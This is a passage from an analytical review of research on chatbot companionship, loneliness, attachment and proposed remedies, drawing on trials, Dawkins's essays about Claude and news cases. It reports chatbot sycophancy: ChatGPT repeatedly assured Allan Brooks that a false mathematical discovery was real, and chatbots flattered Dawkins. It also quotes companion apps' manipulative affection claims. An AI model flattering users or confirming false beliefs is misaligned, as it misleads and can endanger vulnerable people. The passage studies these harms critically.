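People also carry opinions from one chatbot to the next. Hwang and colleagues found that people's views of their own AI companion strongly predicted their views of the new, generic chatbot. At first they saw the two differently, but from the third week their view of the new one moved towards their view of their companion. If feelings carry over too, people's history with other chatbots could explain part of the 2025 link.

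### Lonely people may seek out chatbots

The ChatGPT trial found that heavy users of chatbots tend to be lonelier than light users. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this finding doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) shows how comparisons drawn from everyday use can mislead. The researchers used automated classifiers to look for emotional content, such as affection or requests for support, in ChatGPT conversations. In everyday use, most kinds of emotional content were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were generally more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, so that the difference in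 everyday use reflects who chooses voice and why more than it reflects the effect of voice.

The same could be true of loneliness. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end. The researchers set a minimum of five minutes a day but let people use ChatGPT for longer, so the link between time and loneliness may come from lonely people staying longer. The analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, which solves part of this problem, but it can't account for changes during the trial. For example, if a participant's relationship ended in the second week, they might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

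The effect may also run both ways, with loneliness leading to heavier use and heavier use leaving less time for other people. Akbulut and colleagues found a hint of this: after five days of discussing relationships with AI, people who had used the version without personal information, or the one that remembered earlier chats, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Randomly limiting some people to ten minutes a day and allowing others an hour would be a better test than comparing people who chose their own hours.

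Averages also hide the few people for whom a chatbot matters a great deal. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, Phang and colleagues found that most had almost no emotional conversations by most of their measures, while for a small number more than half of all conversations were emotional. In a smaller group who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations. The survey was meant to measure whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so we can't tell from it whether they also thought it was more intelligent.

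Another problem with records of what people say to companion chatbots is that users have to volunteer them. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) studied users of the role-playing service Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. Those with lower wellbeing were more likely to donate, as were single people and those who disclosed more to chatbots. Donated conversations will therefore look more troubled than the average user's, and the researchers used a statistical correction to allow for this.

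The study's measure of how intensely people use chatbots combines hours with attachment. Participants reported their daily time on Character.AI and rated whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, with an average agreement of 5 out of 7. The researchers checked whether to treat behaviour and attitude separately and found a correlation of 0.88 between them. Stated attachment and reported use therefore went closely together, at least for these users, unlike in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, where most people stopped using Replika once they were no longer paid to talk to it. The Character.AI users had chosen their chatbots and kept coming back, so the study left out anyone who had tried one and lost interest.

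## Case reports of harm and tests of remedies

In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They show in unusual detail how admiration for a chatbot's intelligence can grow into friendship. Nothing in them suggests he was harmed, so they make a useful comparison with cases that ended badly.

### Dawkins and Claudia

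Dawkins (2026), in *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, first tested Claude by asking for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a request Alan Turing had imagined making of a machine in 1950. Claude wrote one in a couple of seconds, and then more in the styles of Keats, Kipling and the famously bad poet William McGonagall. Dawkins next gave it the novel he was writing. Its comments seemed to him so subtle and intelligent that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

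He named this instance of Claude "Claudia", and after nearly two days of conversation he felt he had gained a friend. While they talked, he totally forgot it was a machine. He worried about trying its patience with too many questions. When he suspected it might not be conscious, he kept this to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

Dawkins therefore went from believing that Claude could think to believing that it could feel. The anthropomorphism theory relies on this step, which most people do not take. Dawkins defends it on Darwinian grounds. He assumes that consciousness evolved because it helped animals do something, so he asks what consciousness is for if Claude is as competent as any evolved organism and still isn't conscious.

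He considers three answers. Consciousness might be a useless by-product, pain might have to be felt because an animal could ignore a painless warning, or there might be both conscious and unconscious ways of being competent. All three allow for a clever machine that feels nothing, so his argument is more cautious than his outburst about the novel.

Dawkins may have been drawn in by Claudia's admiration for him as well as by his own admiration for it. When he asked whether it experienced "before" earlier than "after", it called this "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* reproduces a passage in which he told Claudia that he had restless legs, and it replied that it was glad, because this meant he had come back. He thought this was, in one way, the most human thing it had said. We can't tell from his essays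 how much of the friendship came from Claudia's intelligence and how much from its apparent fondness for him.

He knew the chatbots made mistakes. In the second essay, *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), he describes asking another Claude, which he called Claudius, why his hearing aid had stopped working. Claudius took him through various tests without finding the answer, and a human specialist then solved the problem at once. Neither chatbot could work out the time in Oxford, so they kept wishing him good night in the morning. He still found it extremely hard not to treat them as genuine friends.

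Dawkins also knew that chatbots tend to flatter people, so he tried to test for it. He asked one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether Trump was the best. Both listed arguments on each side and declined to choose. But Claudia had talked with him for days and had already laughed at his joke about a Claude unlucky enough to get Trump as its human. When he told Claudia about the test, it said it was embarrassed by the other Claudes. This may have been frankness or flattery of a kind that develops over a long conversation, which a test on new Claudes would miss.

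The science writer James Gleick thinks Dawkins fooled himself, and in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* he calls this the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's program. When Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, Claude mentioned Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. Gleick points out that Claude's training text no doubt included the essay. A language model trained on philosophers' writing can discuss inner life fluently whether or not it has one, so its fluency is weak evidence of an inner life.

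The comparison with ELIZA works less well for intelligence, because Claude did write the sonnets and discuss the novel. Dawkins could be right about Claude's ability but wrong about its feelings. Gleick also assumes that an algorithm cannot be pleased, which is the point in dispute.

### A discovery, a love affair and an update

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times, reconstructs what happened from the transcript. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, the conversation convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to threaten the encryption that protects the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT's replies kept assuring him that it was. He began to doubt it after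 he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. He later sued OpenAI.

Brooks needed to believe only that ChatGPT could judge new mathematics and would tell him if he was wrong, not that it had feelings. Believing that it could judge mathematics has become more reasonable as the models have improved, but a very able adviser may still tell people what they want to hear. His 50 checks were much weaker than they looked because he put them to the same chatbot, in the conversation that had produced the error.

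ChatGPT assured Brooks that he did not sound crazy. Claudius similarly wrote of Dawkins that a shared delusion requires a vulnerable human and "Richard was never that human". Claudius was probably right about Dawkins, but since chatbots reassured both men, the reassurance gave neither of them useful information.

*Human-AI attachment* cites a 2023 Belga news agency report of an earlier case from Belgium, in which a man fell in love with a chatbot called Eliza (unrelated to Weizenbaum's program). His feelings for it became stronger than his feelings for his wife, and he eventually took his own life. His widow told the newspaper La Libre that he had been very anxious about climate change and had come to see technology as the only way out. She said he had offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet.

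If her account is right, he believed artificial intelligence had far more power than any chatbot did. He also loved Eliza, and seems to have treated it as something he could bargain with. We cannot tell from the published accounts which of these mattered most, or what might have happened if he had found a person to confide in.

Distress can also begin when a company changes its product. In early 2023 Replika's maker removed erotic role play from the app. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* cites a study of an online forum which found that users responded with grief, anger and a sense of loss. The review compares these reactions to withdrawal from an addiction but says they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. They also resemble ordinary grief, which is not a sign of addiction.

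*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, describes two studies of Replika users. Researchers in Norway followed 25 users. When updates or faults changed how the chatbot behaved, users lost trust in it, mourned the relationship and in some cases gave it up. A Spanish study examined a Replika forum with more than 70,000 members after a mass deletion of accounts. Some described the deletion as losing a lifeline.

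These users could miss the way Replika used to talk even if they knew it was software. They relied on it staying the same, but its maker could change it overnight.

The table separates what people in each case seem to have believed. "Authority" means accepting what the chatbot said as a reason to believe or do something.

| Case | Intelligence | Feeling | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins | Very high, after tests of its ability | Inclined to think it conscious, but left the question open | Limited, since he noticed errors and saw a specialist |
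| Brooks | High enough to judge new mathematics | Not needed for the delusion | Very high |
| The Belgian man | Apparently high enough to help save the planet | In love, but unclear whether he thought it felt love | Apparently high |
| Replika's users | Seldom mentioned in these accounts | Mixed | Little sign of it |

Dawkins and Brooks both thought highly of a chatbot's intelligence. They differed most in how they used what it told them. Dawkins enjoyed its opinions but took his hearing aid to a specialist. For weeks, Brooks had little evidence that his discovery was real except that ChatGPT said so.

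### What case reports leave out

Case reports can show that a harm is possible, and the better ones, such as the account of Brooks's transcript, show how it unfolded. They cannot show how often it happens, because journalists and doctors hear about people who got into trouble and rarely about people who used a chatbot without problems.

Case reports are also poor evidence that a belief caused the harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 people harmed by chatbots had thought them highly intelligent. If 60 of every 100 unharmed users thought so too, the belief would not be associated with harm. Belief that chatbots can think is common, so it should appear in many case reports even if it does no harm. Belief that chatbots can feel is rarer and would stand out more, but it could be a result of the person's attachment to the chatbot.

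A developing illness can produce both the belief and the heavy use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, feel close to a great discovery and type all night. A chatbot that agrees with everything could then make the episode worse without having started it. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) similarly suggests that heavy use can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. The paper is a viewpoint and does not estimate how rare those cases are.

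Larger collections of cases have some of the same limits. Researchers at the University of British Columbia read 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the posts fell into three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Belief that a chatbot is knowledgeable seems most relevant to the last pattern, because someone who can't stop asking questions must expect good answers, whether or not they feel loved.

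We can't tell from the posts what proportion of users have these problems, because only worried people wrote them. But the posts do suggest that "addiction" covers several kinds of experience. A person who spends all night in a fantasy story and a person who can't stop asking about symptoms may need different help.

### Are these attachments and addictions?

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do, to mean more than liking someone's company. A child who is attached to a parent wants to stay near them, turns to them when upset, explores more confidently because they are there, and protests when they leave. Addiction also has strict criteria, such as losing control over a habit, neglecting other parts of life for it and continuing despite harm.

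Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that applied these definitions to research on chatbots and social robots (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The team examined 12 original studies, ten of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People reported bonds that mattered to them, but their involvement varied widely, and the reviewers found no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

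One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is at most one part of attachment, because a student could find Replika comforting after a bad day and still hardly notice if it disappeared.

The conclusion is limited because the 12 studies are not a complete set. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the reviewers had to recheck their sources afterwards. Evidence that falls short of strict criteria also doesn't show that nobody meets them, because a study without questions about loss of control can't show whether its participants had lost it.

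Others think attachment is the right word. Julian De Freitas argues that bonds with AI companions draw on the same psychological systems people use to give and receive care, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. This could be true even if few of those bonds meet all four criteria, so part of the disagreement is about how strictly to apply the word.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires on AI dependence may mix emotional dependence with practical reliance. An accountant who would struggle to finish her work without a chatbot could score high without feeling attached to the chatbot. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* also cautions that a high dependence score does not prove addiction or harm.

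Researchers could test for a separate problem by studying what happens when a particular chatbot changes. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes that some people struggle to adapt to the loss of one specific AI relationship, beyond any general need for AI, though it presents this as an idea to test and "not an established syndrome". If the idea is right, an equally capable replacement should comfort the accountant but do little for someone grieving over the old Replika. The test would also help show whether people miss a chatbot for its intelligence or for the relationship, since someone who mainly valued its intelligence should be content with another intelligent one.

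Belief in intelligence is only a small part of this research. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another scoping review, links problematic use to seeing an AI as sentient, warm, emotionally intelligent and trustworthy. Of these traits, only emotional intelligence is a thinking ability, and people who say a chatbot has it may mean that it seems kind.

### Reminders that it is an AI

New York and California have both passed laws that require companion chatbots to disclose what they are. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to notify users at the start of a conversation that they are not communicating with a human, though companies need not do this more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

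California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is under 18, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Other states have been considering rules too. Virginia's legislature had two chatbot bills before it in its last session, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a state commission on technology.

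One objection to such notices is that most people already know they are talking to an AI. Everyone in Banks and Li's experiment knew that Jackie was one. Beforehand, their average rating of AI's ability to feel was only 2.31 out of 7, and no participant averaged above 4.7. Brooks also knew that ChatGPT was an AI. A notice every three hours would have reminded him of this up to 100 times during his 300 hours, but would not have addressed the mathematics they discussed.

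*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that familiarity and affection can make conversations with a chatbot personally meaningful even to users who understand the technology. Reminding them that they are talking to a chatbot may mildly annoy them.

A more serious objection is that reminders could hurt isolated people. If a man with no close friends opens a companion app after a terrible evening, a message that nobody is there may make him feel more alone when he most wants company. Reminders could also have the opposite effect to the one lawmakers want. Some people confide in chatbots because no human can judge them, and reminding them of this might encourage them to say more.

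Supporters of the laws can reply that people may know what a chatbot is and still forget it while they talk, as Dawkins did with Claude. Some users, such as young children or people with dementia, may not know in the first place. A break after three hours could also help someone who hasn't noticed how late it is, whatever they believe about the chatbot.

In experiments, AI labels reduced closeness slightly or not at all, which suggests that reminding users they are talking to an AI would have only a small effect on closeness. The effect is probably even smaller than that of the labels, which gave people new information, whereas a reminder mostly repeats what they already know. Severe harm to the average user is therefore also unlikely, but the average could hide a bad reaction among lonely users.

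A direct trial would randomly assign willing users to get the legal reminder, a reminder to take a break that doesn't mention AI, or nothing. To detect an effect as large as that of the AI label on the German students (a quarter of a standard deviation) four times out of five, it would need about 250 people in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251

If half the participants were isolated, the trial would need about four times as many people, or roughly 1,000 per group, to detect a difference of the same size between their reaction and everyone else's. It should also record mood straight after the notice, because a brief but painful reaction might not show up in a monthly average.

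Dawkins's second essay contains an accidental example of how people may treat such messages. Below one of the letters between Claudia and Claudius was an automated note about long conversations, which included a question about whether the replies were still anchored in what was true. The note seems to have concerned the chatbot's behaviour, unlike the notices the laws require. Both chatbots agreed that the warning deserved attention, then carried on much as before. Dawkins wrote in a footnote, "Not sure what this is about. Perhaps the mothership getting bossy."

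### Teaching people how chatbots work

Education could give people information that a one-line notice leaves out. It might work best if it taught habits instead of facts about neural networks. Brooks could have used the simple rule of describing an important claim neutrally to a different chatbot or a person who knows the subject, which is roughly how he got free.

The evidence for teaching as a remedy is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested a video that portrayed language models as machines. It made people warier of self-contradictory answers but did not change how much mental capacity they attributed to the models. If these results apply to longer use, teaching may protect people from bad advice without making them less fond of a chatbot.

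Knowing that chatbots make errors made Dawkins more careful about facts, but it doesn't seem to have weakened his friendship with Claudia. He understood that Claude had learned from huge amounts of text and that chatbots flatter people. ChatGPT had once told him, falsely, that he had married the geneticist Helen Spurway, whom he had never met, and he retold the story to Claudia as a joke between friends.

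Some people in the Reddit study had already tried to cut down. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that deleting the apps had mixed results, while other hobbies helped some of those caught up in role play. According to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, a Drexel University study of teenagers proposes adding tools to the apps, such as usage tracking, emotional check-ins and limits that users set for themselves. These tools address the habit directly, so they would suit someone who already knows what a lesson could teach.

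### Less human chatbots

Another approach is to make chatbots seem less like people. A study in Singapore suggests that this could drive away fewer customers than companies may fear. Researchers had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar and a local way of speaking. According to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), participants were keener to use it if its replies felt genuine and the conversation felt close and mutual, but less keen if they found it more humanlike.

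The headline goes further than the study. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the researchers did not test whether a less humanlike design would attract more people or prevent dependence. If people want a chatbot that feels close and genuine, removing its face and human name may leave the main attraction in place.

A more direct remedy would be to restrict what a chatbot says about the relationship. In *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman (2026) reports that the psychologist Sherry Turkle would start with the word "I", which Turkle calls a deception whenever a program says it. Developers answer that people will see human qualities in machines anyway. Cooperman admits that she named every car she ever drove, but unlike a chatbot, a car never told her it was glad she had come back.

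Removing "I" from chatbots' replies would be a crude measure, because it would rule out harmless sentences such as "I can't open that file" and still allow "this system will always cherish you", which could mislead people about love. Rules about claims of affection, loneliness or need would address the problem more directly.

Some companies tell users that their chatbots care about them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, documents that Replika's website has called the chatbot "The AI companion who cares" and promised that it is always on the user's side. Neuroscience News reports that people who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a warning that they would lose "the love we shared". A rule against that warning would be easy to write and would hardly reduce users' enjoyment of their conversations.

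Limits on warm language can make users less attached to a chatbot. Adolescents felt less close to a candid chatbot, and adults in the month-long British trial missed the colder versions less. But the colder versions did not improve people's emotional health on average, so the main reasons for such limits are honesty and concern for the minority of users who come to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

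Making a chatbot less affectionate can itself distress existing users, as it did at Replika. A company could start with new accounts, and give existing users notice and a way to keep their old conversations. Researchers could then compare people who joined just before the change with those who joined just after, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

### Which belief needs correcting

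None of these remedies requires telling people that chatbots are stupid. That would be misleading, given what current models can do, and it probably would not have helped in the cases above. Brooks went wrong by treating the chatbot's agreement as proof, and Replika's users suffered because a chatbot they loved changed. If Ana lowered her rating of chatbot intelligence from 6 to 3, she might enjoy her conversations less and ignore good advice, but still be just as open to flattery.

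The belief that chatbots are infallible is different because it is false and people can test it. Ana can ask a chatbot about a subject she knows well and count the mistakes, or put each side of a question to it in separate conversations, as Dawkins did. She may still think it is very intelligent but also often too agreeable, and she would know when to check its answers.

The belief that a chatbot cares is harder to correct because it combines several claims. Scientists dispute whether Claude feels anything, so a notice saying that it certainly feels nothing would go beyond the evidence. Whether a companion will always be there is a much easier question, because its maker can change it, charge more for it or shut it down. Ana can understand this without deciding whether it has an inner life.

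The beliefs may also affect one another. People who credit AI with more thought tend to credit it with more feeling, and Dawkins explicitly argued from the first to the second. A campaign against the belief that machines have feelings could therefore make some people underrate what chatbots can do. Researchers who test a lesson or a notice should measure all three beliefs afterwards, as well as how often people check what the chatbot tells them.
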